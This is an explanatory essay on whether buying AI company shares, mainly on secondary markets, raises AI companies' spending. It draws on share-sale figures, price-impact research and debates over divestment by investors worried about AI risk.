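# Does buying AI company shares on secondary markets speed up AI development?

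## How a higher share price could give an AI company more to spend

A company raises money by selling new shares, which the buyers can later resell on the secondary market. Almost all everyday share buying happens there. Someone who buys Alphabet or Nvidia shares through a broker pays a previous owner, and the company receives nothing.

People who think advanced AI is dangerous and want it to arrive more slowly disagree about whether to buy AI company shares on secondary markets. Some expect the companies to grow enormously and want part of the gains, often to give away. Others think buying the shares helps the companies, even though the money goes to the seller. A purchase speeds up AI only if it raises the share price and the higher price leads the company to spend more on chips, data centers and researchers. Many economists doubt that a single buyer can raise the price. If the price does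 rise, the effect on spending depends on how the company pays for what it builds.

### Who receives the money

In a primary purchase, an investor buys newly issued shares or bonds from the company, which receives the money. In a secondary purchase, the money goes to the shareholder selling existing shares, not to the company.

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. About 1.103 billion of these were new, and existing holders sold the other 24 million. Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees and the existing holders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The price rose on November 19, the first day of trading on the Nasdaq exchange, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic received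 no money from that rise because it had already sold its shares at $83.

A secondary purchase can still affect the company through its cost of capital, the yearly return it must offer investors to raise money from them. If investors expect a company to pay out $8 a share every year, indefinitely, and a share costs $100, buyers earn 8% a year. If eager buyers push the price to $110 while the business stays the same, new buyers accept 8/110, or about 7.3%, and the company's cost of capital falls to that level. To raise $10 billion, the company now has to issue about 91 million shares instead of 100 million. It also becomes worthwhile to build a data center that would earn 7.5% a year, since that return is now above the cost of capital.

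Share prices mostly rise because investors expect larger profits, and a company with better prospects would build more whatever its shares cost. The argument that buying shares speeds up AI development therefore depends on the part of a price rise that comes from demand for the shares rather than from a change in the business.

### What a company can do with a higher price

Investors who avoid AI shares because buying them might speed up AI development usually point to fundraising first. When Anthropic went public, it also sold 313 million new shares, for $26 billion, to seven chip and technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Across both sales, each extra dollar on the share price brought in about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price was above the range Anthropic had set and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.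 *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, the same new shares would have raised roughly $39 billion more.

A company can also pay for acquisitions in shares. Buying a startup for $1 billion takes 10 million shares at $100 and about 9.1 million at $110, so the existing owners give up less of their company. The same arithmetic applies to wages. AI companies pay much of their researchers' compensation in shares, and when each share is worth more, a given pay package uses up fewer of them and leaves the cash for computing. (A high price can work the other way too, since it makes some of those researchers rich enough to leave.)

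A higher share price has the opposite effect when a company is buying back its own shares, because it pays more for each one and has less cash left.

### Shares in companies that have not listed

An investor can buy the listed shares of a company such as Alphabet, existing shares in a private company, or new shares in a funding round or an initial public offering (IPO), the sale that accompanies a first listing. When investors buy new shares, the company gets the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round completed in spring 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either listing or reaching a technological milestone.

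The effect of buying existing shares in private companies is harder to judge. These shares change hands mostly in tender offers, in which a company arranges for its staff and early investors to sell at a set price. Buying shares in a tender offer is legally a secondary purchase like any other, but there are reasons to think it helps the company more than buying shares on a stock exchange does.

One reason is that investors who think a private company's shares are overpriced can do little to bring the price down. When a listed share is overpriced, professional investors can sell it or short it, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Private companies usually control who may buy their shares, and investors who own none have almost no way to bet against them. A high price paid by one enthusiastic buyer can therefore stand until the next deal, which may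 be months later.

Share sales may also help a company retain staff. Employees of a private company may owe tax on shares they cannot sell, and may leave for an employer that pays in cash. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares over five years. OpenAI alone ran at least eight sales, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. Wilson says these sales ease the pressure on companies when staff cannot turn their shares into money.

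In August 2026, OpenAI spent about $7 billion buying shares from current and former staff, whereas it had invited outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares in earlier sales, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The $7 billion was about 6% of what OpenAI had raised in the spring. If OpenAI would have bought the shares anyway, an outsider who buys them instead saves OpenAI the purchase price, which has almost the same effect as buying new shares from the company.

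The price in a staff sale may also serve as a starting point for the next funding round. OpenAI's sale of October 2025 valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion earlier that year, according to Barchart's *OpenAI valued at 500 billion in latest funding round*. Its next big round valued it at $730 billion before the new money. The staff sale may have helped investors get used to the higher figure, but OpenAI's business was also growing quickly, and there are too few prices to separate the two explanations. In August 2026 the funding round clearly influenced the buyback price instead, since OpenAI used the $852 billion valuation from the round it had just closed.

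The recent sales also had more willing buyers than sellers, so one more buyer is less likely to have mattered. OpenAI authorized the sale of up to $10.3 billion of shares in October 2025, and employees offered only about two thirds of that. Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026 was smaller than the $5 to 6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. Employees may have expected a better price after the listing, according to 金融界. When the company fixes the price and shares run short, an extra buyer mainly takes shares that someone else would have bought. Any effect would come in the next deal, if the company sees the unmet demand and asks for a higher price.

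Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so this argument applies mainly to OpenAI, whose own listing Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027.

### Whether the largest companies need the money

In March 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, advised against investing in companies that might run short of funds. But he thought the share prices of Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had little or no effect on their funding, because they had practically unlimited cash. A company that pays for its data centers out of profits doesn't need money from investors, so the terms they would offer hardly matter.

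This was a fair description in 2023. By 2026, some investors who worried about AI risk argued that it was out of date, because the big technology companies had started borrowing heavily to build data centers. A company that needs outside money has reason to care how much it costs to raise.

In late 2026, some large technology companies were spending more than their operations brought in. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $9.1 billion more than it took in. Oracle, which rents out computing power, brought in $23.1 billion and had $28.5 billion of capital spending. Amazon has raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $220 billion, and Meta expects its own cash flow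 to turn negative soon, according to 凤凰网's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026).

Bonds have covered most of the gap. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $108 billion of debt in all of 2025 and $194 billion in 2026 by July 7, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business*. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed another $50 billion and 15 billion euros between October 29 and November 5, according to Moltzen.

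Microsoft still fits the 2023 description best. In the summer, Stratechery described it as the only large cloud company not borrowing to build, with $19.6 billion left over in a quarter after capital spending. Microsoft has sold bonds since then, but it has $4 billion of old debt to repay in February 2027, so the bond sale is weak evidence that it is short of money.

Most of this outside money is debt, however, and a share purchase affects the cost of borrowing only indirectly. Lenders are owed a fixed sum, so they care about whether the company can repay it. A high share price reassures them mainly because the company could issue shares if it got into trouble. The terms they offer vary a lot. On bonds due in 2046, Oracle pays 8.65% a year, Meta 7.35% and Microsoft 6.15%, so Oracle pays $250 million a year more than Microsoft on every $10 billion borrowed. That difference depends far more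 on how much Oracle already owes, and how it will repay it, than on who holds its shares.

Share issues, which resumed in 2026, are the better evidence for the acceleration argument. Alphabet announced in June that it would raise $85 billion by selling shares, $10 billion of them to Berkshire Hathaway. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock by late October, with a $60 billion plan behind it, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). A week later Oracle began raising about $20 billion through a mix of shares and bonds, according to 金融界's *科技巨头继续密集“借钱”投AI* (2026). In a sale the size of Alphabet's, a 1% higher share price would bring in another $850 million. These companies may come to rely more on selling shares. By the summer, investors' orders for new technology bonds had fallen from five times the amount on offer to less than twice, and Stratechery interpreted Alphabet's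 share sale as a search for funding beyond the bond market.

*Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for its IPO on October 26 to raise capital for the AI buildout. It had already raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. On those numbers, a slightly lower share price would not have changed anything Anthropic did in 2026. But Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. The cash it held before the listing and the new money total about $249 billion, less than a third of those commitments, so the rest has to come from revenue or further fundraising. If the share price matters to Anthropic, it probably does so by affecting how much computing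 the company is willing to commit to years ahead.

### What companies do when their shares rise

A company that raises outside money wouldn't necessarily build less if the money cost a little more. In the best-known test of this, *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler reasoned that share prices should affect investment most at companies that have to issue shares to pay for their next project. They ranked US companies by an index of this dependence, which is higher for companies with little cash, weak cash flow and a lot of debt. Investment was almost three times as sensitive to the share price in the most dependent fifth of companies as in the least dependent fifth.

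Good prospects raise share prices and investment together, so the paper also looks at how the shares performed afterwards. High investment tended to come before poor returns, and more strongly so at the dependent companies, as one would expect if those companies had been investing because their shares were overpriced.

This supports Mowshowitz's 2023 distinction but changes which companies fall on each side of it. Microsoft's plans still don't seem to depend on its share price. That seems much less true of Oracle and of the smaller firms that borrow to build data centers. However, the study covers ordinary companies from before the AI boom, and its index would class Anthropic as independent because of the company's large cash holdings, without counting its $800 billion in commitments.

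*Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), by Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber, gives a reason to expect small effects even when a company does depend on outside money. It uses what managers told investors on conference calls about the return they require from new projects. This required return moved in the same direction as the cost of capital, but by considerably less than the one-for-one change that textbook theory predicts. A fall of 10 basis points in the cost of capital would then lower the required return by only part of that, and would matter only for projects that had narrowly missed it.

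There may be few such projects in AI at present. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says that even $220 billion of capital spending this year will not meet demand for Amazon's cloud computing, and the company's cloud division says it is sold out into 2028. Managers who believe this will build as much as they can whether capital costs 7% or 8%. The supply of chips, power and finished buildings is part of what limits them. Where that supply is fixed for a year or two, cheaper capital lets one company outbid another for the same chips without adding to the total. Over a longer period, chipmakers and power companies can respond to the higher bids by expanding, and the extra money then buys extra computing.

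## Why many argue that one investor's purchase is negligible

Even at a company that depends on outside money, a secondary purchase matters only if it moves the share price. Many people who worry about AI think an ordinary investor's purchase doesn't move it, because professional investors decide what the shares are worth and trade against anyone who pushes the price away from that value.

### The informed-investor argument

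Fund managers who follow a large company estimate the value of its shares, usually by forecasting its profits, and trade when the market price differs from their estimate. Suppose most of them value a chipmaker at $100 a share. If amateur investors push the price to $101, the managers sell until it is back near $100, and if other investors' selling lowers it to $99, the managers buy. These funds together control trillions of dollars, so a small purchase by someone who knows nothing the managers don't should have no lasting effect on the price.

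The economist James Miller has applied this argument to divestment. When worried investors sell and the price falls, people who only want a profit can buy the shares, and many such people watch large listed companies. A commenter in *Ethical AI investments?*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that if the funds correct the price at once, spending $1 on Microsoft shares just gives those funds $1 in cash, which seems harmless.

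Small investors have sometimes moved prices a long way, however, when a great many of them bought the same shares at once. GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, was worth little more than $1 billion in January 2021 when small investors began driving its shares from under $20 to more than $300. Funds that had bet against the company lost billions. Shares in Tesla, a larger company, rose sharply after it announced a stock split in 2020, although a split changes the number of shares and not the business. Individuals held more than 40% of Tesla on one 2023 estimate, compared with about 30% of Nvidia and less than a quarter of Microsoft. One person buying Alphabet shares adds far less demand than those investors did together, and Alphabet is worth far more than GameStop was.

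Some professional investors don't use target prices. Momentum traders buy whatever has been rising, so they add to a small price rise instead of reversing it. Index funds hold each company in proportion to its market value, without judging whether the price is right. As savers move money into index funds, less remains with the managers who trade against wrong prices. Defenders of the argument reply that this shift took tens of trillions of dollars, far more than any charity could move. That is true, but a small buyer doesn't need to cause such a shift. If fewer investors now trade against each purchase, every purchase, however small, has a somewhat larger effect.

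Target prices are also imprecise. Two competent analysts can disagree by 20% about what an AI company is worth, and neither will sell because someone's $10,000 purchase has raised the price by a tiny fraction of a cent. Investors do tend to hold a little less of a company as its price rises, and the more they reduce their holdings in total, the less of the purchase's effect remains. Funds would eliminate the effect if they were willing to sell unlimited amounts just above their target prices, but they aren't, partly because a very large holding in one company is risky.

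### An estimate for Microsoft

Another commenter in the 2023 discussion tried to estimate how much a sale of Microsoft shares would reduce its spending on AI. The commenter first argued that a $1,000 purchase of Microsoft shares makes Microsoft at most $1,000 richer. If the benefit were larger, Microsoft would profit from buying its own shares and would keep buying until the benefit fell to $1,000 or less. This argument assumes that Microsoft would notice a gain that is very hard to measure. A reply gave the simpler argument that a $1 purchase helps Microsoft most when Microsoft itself sells the share, which gives it one more dollar to spend.

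The estimate concerns Microsoft's borrowing costs. The shares cost about $300 at the time, and the commenter supposed that Microsoft could borrow at 2% a year. If the shares fell by $200, lenders might see more risk and ask for 4%. Spread evenly, that is a rise of 0.0001 percentage points for each cent the shares fall. Microsoft owed about $60 billion, so a price one cent lower for a year would cost it an extra $60,000 in interest. The commenter guessed that selling $300,000 of shares would lower the price by one cent for one month, which would cost Microsoft $5,000. If a tenth of its spending goes to AI, the sale reduces AI spending by $500, or about 17 cents for every $100 of shares sold.

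Only the share price and the debt come from data. The commenter made up the interest rates and thought the one cent and the one month were both probably big overestimates. They got the tenth by dividing a guessed $5 billion in AI spending by total spending of about $50 billion.

The assumed link between the share price and the interest rate is probably too strong. When Microsoft's shares fall by two thirds, something has usually gone wrong at Microsoft, and lenders react to that. If the shares fall because someone is worried about AI, lenders have learned nothing about whether Microsoft will repay them. A tenth, on the other hand, is probably too low. As the same reply pointed out, Microsoft might spend most of an extra dollar on AI even if most of its average dollar goes elsewhere. (Others say a cash-rich company would spend none of it, which ashl, in *ashl's shortform*, disputes.)

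The result rises in proportion to both the debt and the share of spending that goes to AI. With $120 billion of debt and half of all spending on AI, the $500 becomes $5,000, still less than 2% of the sale. New borrowing could matter more. The commenter assumed that Microsoft's debt was steady, so that it refinanced only a little each month. If Microsoft instead sold a $10 billion, 20-year bond during the month when its shares were a cent lower, it would pay $10,000 more interest every year, or $200,000 in all. It is hard to believe that a $300,000 sale could cost Microsoft that much, which suggests that one cent for a month is indeed too large an estimate of the price drop.

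The sale could even help Microsoft, which had been buying back more shares than it issued, because a lower price makes buybacks cheaper. If Microsoft retired a net 30 million shares a year, a price one cent lower for a month would save it $25,000, five times the extra interest. The commenter noticed that buybacks would have the opposite effect and set that effect to zero. But companies usually decide how much money to spend on buybacks, not how many shares to buy, so a lower price gets them more shares without saving any money. For companies that were selling new shares in 2026, such as Alphabet and Meta, a lower price is a cost.

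### Small chances and expected effects

The commenter had first argued, more simply, that if the price doesn't visibly change between the first share someone sells and the last, the sale has probably moved it by less than a cent, which is unlikely to affect anything Microsoft does. Someone objected that a low probability of an effect doesn't make the expected effect negligible. The commenter agreed, and made the estimate to defend the stronger claim that the expected effect is negligible too.

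Share prices usually move in steps of a cent. A purchase with a 1 in 250 chance of raising the price by a cent raises it by 0.004 cents on average, although the buyer will almost certainly see no change. Company decisions also come in steps. Slightly cheaper funding almost never changes whether Amazon builds a data center, but occasionally a project is only just approved. If a purchase has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $1 billion project to go ahead, it adds $100 of spending on average.

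Some people who think AI might kill everyone point out that even a tiny increase in that risk is a very large expected harm. The same stakes apply to whatever good the investor could do with the profits, so the useful comparison is between the harm from a few hundred dollars of extra AI spending and the good that the extra return on $300,000 could do.

Another participant in the discussion compared buying the shares to voting for a terrible candidate because one vote won't decide the election. The commenter replied that such a vote gains the voter nothing, while an investor expects to make money, and also rejected multiplying the harm by the number of people who reason the same way. Multiplying wouldn't change much, because a thousand similar investors would do a thousand times the harm and make a thousand times the profit. The balance between harm and profit changes only if the harm grows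 faster than the number of buyers, as it might when many investors buy into one small company at once.

### Whether one buyer displaces or attracts others

One person's investment may also change what other investors do. Some people think it mostly displaces their money, because a company that gets funds from one investor raises less from the rest. On this view, the company ends up with slightly more money, on slightly better terms, but gains less than the sum invested. Others think it attracts money, because when one person invests a dollar, someone else is encouraged to invest another, and the company can then borrow against both.

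Both arguments apply best to primary purchases. A well-known backer can help a startup find other investors, but one more offer adds little when investors already want more shares than the company is selling.

In a secondary purchase, the seller may put the cash into another AI company. Other investors can see the price and the volume of trading but usually not who bought or why. Since the buyer might know something, they treat buying as a possible sign of good news and raise the price they are willing to pay. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) reviews evidence that price movements come mostly from the flow of buy and sell orders, whether or not the traders are informed.

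### Research on price impact

Uninformed trades would have no lasting effect on price if informed investors completely undid them. Bouchaud concludes that buying $1 of a company's shares raises its market value by roughly $1 on average. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so at that rate a $300,000 sale lowers the price by about 0.004 cents. A one-cent drop, as in the 2023 estimate, would take $74 million off Microsoft's value, about 250 times the amount sold.

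One cent is a more reasonable estimate of the price change in the first few minutes. Traders often assume that a trade's immediate impact grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, a $300,000 sale might move Microsoft's share price by a few cents before most of the effect faded. With a lasting effect of 0.004 cents, the 2023 estimate of $500 falls to about $2 if the effect lasts a month, or about $240 if it lasts ten years. The extra interest on the 20-year bond falls from $200,000 to about $800.

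When Microsoft's market value rises by $1, the company can't spend that dollar. A company that issues new shares worth 5% of its market value while the price is higher receives about 5 cents of each extra dollar.

Stock indexes are a good test because index funds have to buy shares of any company that joins the index, whatever the price. In *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (1986), Andrei Shleifer found that shares rose by almost 3% when Standard & Poor's announced that they would join the S&P 500. Index funds were then buying at most about 3% of each company, so $1 of buying again added about $1 to a company's market value. In *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022), Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that the rise had shrunk from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s, although index funds had become much larger.

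The later result is the best evidence for the informed-investor argument. When traders know that a buyer is only following an index, they can prepare for the purchase and supply the shares cheaply. (The decline is also partly due to many companies joining from an index of medium-sized firms, since funds tracking that index were selling those companies' shares at the same time.) By contrast, nobody announces an individual's purchase in advance, so other traders can't be sure the buyer has no private information.

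People who think purchases matter sometimes cite a much larger figure. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that $1 put into the stock market as a whole raises its total value by about $5, because few investors are free to sell when prices rise. Many institutions have rules about how to split their money, such as 80% in shares and 20% in bonds. When households move savings from bonds into shares, those institutions can't simply sell them shares and hold bonds instead, so prices have to rise a long way before enough shares come up for sale.

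Dividend payments also seem to move the whole market. Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile?* describes research by Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon, who found that between 1926 and 2020 the market tended to rise more on days when companies paid out more in dividends. Investors were putting the cash back into shares. Companies announce these payments in advance, so the payments themselves were not news.

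Someone who sells other shares to buy Nvidia adds no money to the stock market, so the $5 figure doesn't apply. The best guess is that each dollar moved raises Nvidia's market value by about $1 and lowers that of the companies whose shares were sold by about as much. The effect is smaller partly because funds can swap one company for another without breaking their rules. If the investor sold Alphabet shares, much of the effect on AI spending may cancel out. Selling an S&P 500 fund may also cancel some of it, because the fund already holds Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Buying Nvidia with bank savings adds money to the market, but the resulting $5 is spread over thousands of companies, most of which don't build AI.

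### Buyers too large for the argument

A participant in the 2023 discussion asked where the boundary lies between small investors who have no impact and big investors who have all of it. If $1 of buying always adds about $1 of value, there is no boundary, and someone who buys $16 billion of shares has roughly 50,000 times the effect of someone who buys $300,000.

Under a proposal called open global investment, people and governments around the world would own shares in the leading AI companies. One suggestion is that governments avoid speeding up AI progress by buying only listed shares on the secondary market, not new shares in IPOs or other sales. But purchases that large would very likely raise the price. On Bouchaud's figure, buying $150 billion of Anthropic shares would raise its $1.5 trillion valuation by about 10%. If that money came from outside the stock market, Gabaix and Koijen's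 estimate implies that the total value of all shares would rise by about $750 billion. Informed investors could push prices back only by selling on a similar scale, and few have that many shares.

In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, founded in 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, nearly collapsed because it held too much of a few AI companies. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the fund's capital at $45 billion before the crisis, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives a figure of more than $20 billion. The fund had bet heavily on memory-chip and data-center companies, reportedly borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

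When those shares fell, the fund's banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, explains that the fund's holdings were so large and concentrated that selling some of them reduced the value of the collateral behind its remaining loans. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. On July 30 the fund sold about $16 billion of shares to another hedge fund, Citadel, at more than 10% below the market price. It lost 67% that month and had about $10 billion left.

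Prices recovered as soon as the forced seller was gone. Nebius, a data-center company, rose more than 30% from its low, and the energy company Bloom Energy rose as much as 40%, according to 华尔街见闻's *拯救AI交易？* (2026). Situational Awareness had owned 5.6% of Nebius in May and about 2% of Bloom. The rebounds were much larger than they would be if each dollar of shares sold changed a company's value by $1, but the sales were not the only cause. Other traders had been selling ahead of the fund, and Microsoft had just reported strong results, which eased worries about AI spending.

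The informed-investor argument also predicts this quick recovery, and Citadel did buy once the price was low enough. But attracting a buyer for holdings of that size took a discount of more than 10%, and a company that had to raise money during those weeks would have received much worse terms.

The fund Situational Awareness is more likely to affect what a smaller company like SharonAI can build than what Microsoft can, because the same purchase is a much larger part of the smaller company's value. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that by the end of September the fund had a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the fund's part in the drop is unclear, because AI shares were falling generally and filings don't show whether the fund sold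 any of its stake.

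## Christiano's case for small divestments and the research on its size

When someone sells AI shares, the buyers end up with more of their money in AI than before, and they want a slightly better return for the extra risk. In a 2019 blog post, *Analyzing divestment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this gives divestment (selling, or declining to hold, shares in a company because of what it does) a small lasting effect. He also argued that a small sale costs the seller almost nothing, so it can still be worth making. He explained the case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. His examples were oil and animal farming, not AI.

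### Why other investors don't fully replace the seller

Christiano argues that other investors do not fully undo a sale, because they buy the shares only at a slightly lower price. An industry such as oil has idiosyncratic risk, meaning risk that does not move with the whole market. An investor with 1% of their savings in oil hardly notices a bad year for the industry, but one with 10% does, and wants a higher expected return before buying more.

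Christiano used a bond to explain how this affects the company. Suppose the meat producer Tyson wants to borrow a dollar to raise one more chicken. Someone who objects asks to borrow the dollar from the investor who was about to lend it to Tyson, and promises to pay whatever Tyson pays its bondholders. Shorting Tyson's bonds amounts to this. The investor is just as happy with either loan, but Tyson now has to find another lender. The next one already holds about as much Tyson debt as they want, so they ask for a little more interest. Christiano thinks shares work in much the same way.

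A purchase does the reverse. It takes some of the risk off other investors, who then accept a slightly lower return.

### Why the first dollar costs almost nothing

An investor with sensibly diversified savings has bought AI shares up to the point where one more dollar would not be worth the risk, so owning one dollar less makes almost no difference to them. Each further dollar they sell costs them more than the last. Their total cost therefore grows with the square of the amount sold, while the effect on the company grows only in proportion to that amount.

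The calculation below is a reconstruction from a standard model of investing, not Christiano's own. The seller has wealth w and sells an amount D of AI shares, and all other investors together have wealth W. All investors have the same risk aversion, g, and v is the idiosyncratic variance of AI shares over a year.

- The sale costs the seller gvD²/(2w) a year in lost diversification.
- The yearly return that other investors require from AI shares rises by gvD/W.

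Suppose the seller has $100,000, other investors have $50 trillion, and AI companies are worth $5 trillion. If g is 3 and v is 0.04 (typical yearly swings of 20%), selling $1,000 costs the seller 60 cents a year and raises the return required from the whole sector by $12 a year.

| Amount sold | Yearly cost to the seller | Rise in the sector's required return, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
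| $1,000 | $0.60 | $12 | 20 |
| $10,000 (the whole holding) | $60 | $120 | 2 |
| $110,000 (the whole holding, plus a short position ten times as large) | $7,260 | $1,320 | 0.2 |

Both formulas contain gv, so it drops out of the ratio. If v were 0.01, selling $1,000 would cost 15 cents and raise the required return by $3, so the ratio would still be 20 to 1. Christiano calls this a cancellation. When a sector has little idiosyncratic risk, other investors offset nearly all of a sale, but the seller also gives up almost nothing.

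The higher return affects AI companies only when they raise new money, so the $12 does not reduce spending on AI by $12. If AI companies raise $250 billion in a year, the extra return on that $250 billion comes to 60 cents a year, the same as the seller's cost. Even those 60 cents may not change what the companies build while chips and power are scarce.

The calculation also assumes that the seller thinks AI shares are fairly priced, but many people who worry about AI think the market underestimates it. In this model, someone who expects AI shares to return five percentage points a year more than other investors expect would want about half of their savings in them. Selling a little of that holding would still cost them almost nothing, but owning no AI shares would cost them about $1,600 a year and raise the sector's required return by only $620. The argument therefore gives people like this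 a reason to hold slightly less, but a much weaker reason to hold none.

Christiano thought that people who consider ethical consumption worthwhile might be justified in going further and shorting ten times their original holding. If a sector makes up 0.1% of the market, this costs our investor less than a dollar a year, but if it makes up 10%, it costs 7% of their savings every year.

Christiano preferred to divest through a fund that shorts the worst companies and buys similar ones. For example, it could short the poultry producer with worse animal welfare and buy its competitor, so that most of the risk of poultry farming cancels out. An investor might put 0.1% or 1% of their savings into it. An AI version could short a reckless developer and buy a careful one, but it would make capital cheaper for the careful one, which doesn't help someone who wants all developers to slow down.

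Fees can easily outweigh such small benefits. Christiano said he would not move his savings from an index fund charging about 0.07% to a more ethical one charging 0.1%. The difference is about $26 a year on $100,000, over forty times what it costs to sell $1,000 of AI shares in the example.

Christiano thought "the total effect is probably not that big." He expected people to conclude that divestment does much less than its supporters assume, but is still reasonable because it costs little.

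### Hillebrandt's objections

Hauke Hillebrandt has argued that donors should sometimes own shares in the industries they oppose, a strategy called mission hedging. He also gave four reasons to doubt that divestment is worth the effort. Jonas Vollmer replied to them and considered how they apply to AI.

Hillebrandt doubts that divestment moves share prices much. Christiano's argument allows for a small effect, because whatever makes the effect small also makes selling the shares cheap. Vollmer found Christiano more convincing on this point, though Vollmer had followed the debate only superficially.

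Hillebrandt also argued, as Mowshowitz did about the technology giants, that a company with plenty of cash would produce as much as before even if its share price fell. This objection is harder to answer. Vollmer again sided with Christiano, but the cancellation doesn't help here, because when a company doesn't need outside money, the benefit of selling its shares shrinks while the cost stays the same. The case for divesting is therefore weaker for Microsoft than for Oracle, even if the sale moves both share prices equally.

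Hillebrandt also thinks Christiano focuses too much on the first dollar divested. He agrees that divesting it costs nothing, but says costs rise after that, and someone has to decide which companies to sell and set up a fund that few people would want. Vollmer found this argument strong in general but thought it might not apply to AI, because there was no divestment movement against AI companies and the donors' investments were tiny compared with the technology giants.

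The last objection is that the money could do more elsewhere. Hillebrandt quotes Christiano as saying that an investor could give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5. Hillebrandt doubts this, since businesses could then dominate a market by shorting their competitors, but he assumes a ratio of ten to one for the sake of argument. The fossil fuel industry takes in about $10 trillion a year, so at that ratio, shutting it down through divestment would cost $1 trillion. Hillebrandt thinks clean energy research would be a better use of the money.

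If anything, this calculation is too favorable to divestment, because the high ratio of effect to cost applies only to small sales and would disappear well before an industry closed. This also answers the concern about competitors, since nobody could ruin a rival with a trade that is cheap only when it is small.

For AI, Vollmer estimated that cutting the largest technology companies' output by 1% would cost donors around $10 billion. He thought they could put the money to better use, especially since it was unclear whether the cut would do good or harm. His figure looks too high. If each dollar of cost removed $10 of output, $10 billion would remove $100 billion, far more than 1% of those companies' sales. The comparison with other uses of the money is still fair for anyone considering a large sacrifice. It matters less for a sale that costs 60 cents a year, because 60 cents would fund very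 little safety research.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

The best-known estimate of the total effect comes from two finance professors, Jonathan Berk of Stanford and Jules van Binsbergen of Wharton. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), they compare a market in which everyone is willing to own every company with one in which some investors refuse to own "dirty" companies. The dirty companies' cost of capital rises by approximately

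market risk premium × (divesting wealth / remaining wealth) × f × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets. The dirty companies make up a fraction f of total market value, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of the other companies. When ρ is close to 1, the two groups are good substitutes, and investors will swap one for the other for very little extra return.

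Berk and van Binsbergen use a premium of 6%, an f of 27% and a correlation of 0.93, all for the US market. About 2% of the money in mutual funds was in funds with social or environmental criteria, so they divide 2 by 98. This gives an increase in the cost of capital of about 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), though they report 0.44. Using industry groups' claim that a third of all money follows such criteria raises the result to only about 11 basis points. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, 86% of investors would have to divest to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

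They also checked what happened when companies joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible US companies. Joining raised the share price by 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero. This rules out a dramatic effect but only weakly supports the estimate of 0.44 basis points, because a change that small in the cost of capital would move a typical share price by roughly 0.05%, too little for the test to pick up.

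Nobody has good data on how much money avoids AI companies for safety reasons, so applying the formula to AI requires assumptions. Suppose investors with a combined $20 billion refuse to own AI shares, other investors have $60 trillion, AI companies make up 30% of the market and the correlation is 0.9. The AI companies' cost of capital then rises by about 0.01 basis points. A company raising $10 billion would have to offer investors about $11,000 more a year, which is trivial compared with the $250 million gap between Oracle's and Microsoft's borrowing costs. With a correlation of 0.7, the effect would be nearly three times as large but still negligible.

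The two calculations use almost the same model, so this result does not refute Christiano. The divesting investors' wealth times f is the amount they sell, D, and the risk premium times (1 − ρ²) takes the place of gv. In the AI example, investors with $20 billion sell about $6 billion of AI shares. They lose about $10 million a year in diversification, or 0.05% of their wealth, and the return required from AI companies rises by about $20 million a year. This 2 to 1 ratio is the same as for the small investor who sells everything. The total effect and the divesting investors' costs are both tiny because these investors own so little of the market.

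Divestment at this scale almost certainly doesn't noticeably change what companies do, which is the question Berk and van Binsbergen study. Christiano asks whether divesting is worthwhile for an individual, which depends on what else the same small sacrifice could achieve.

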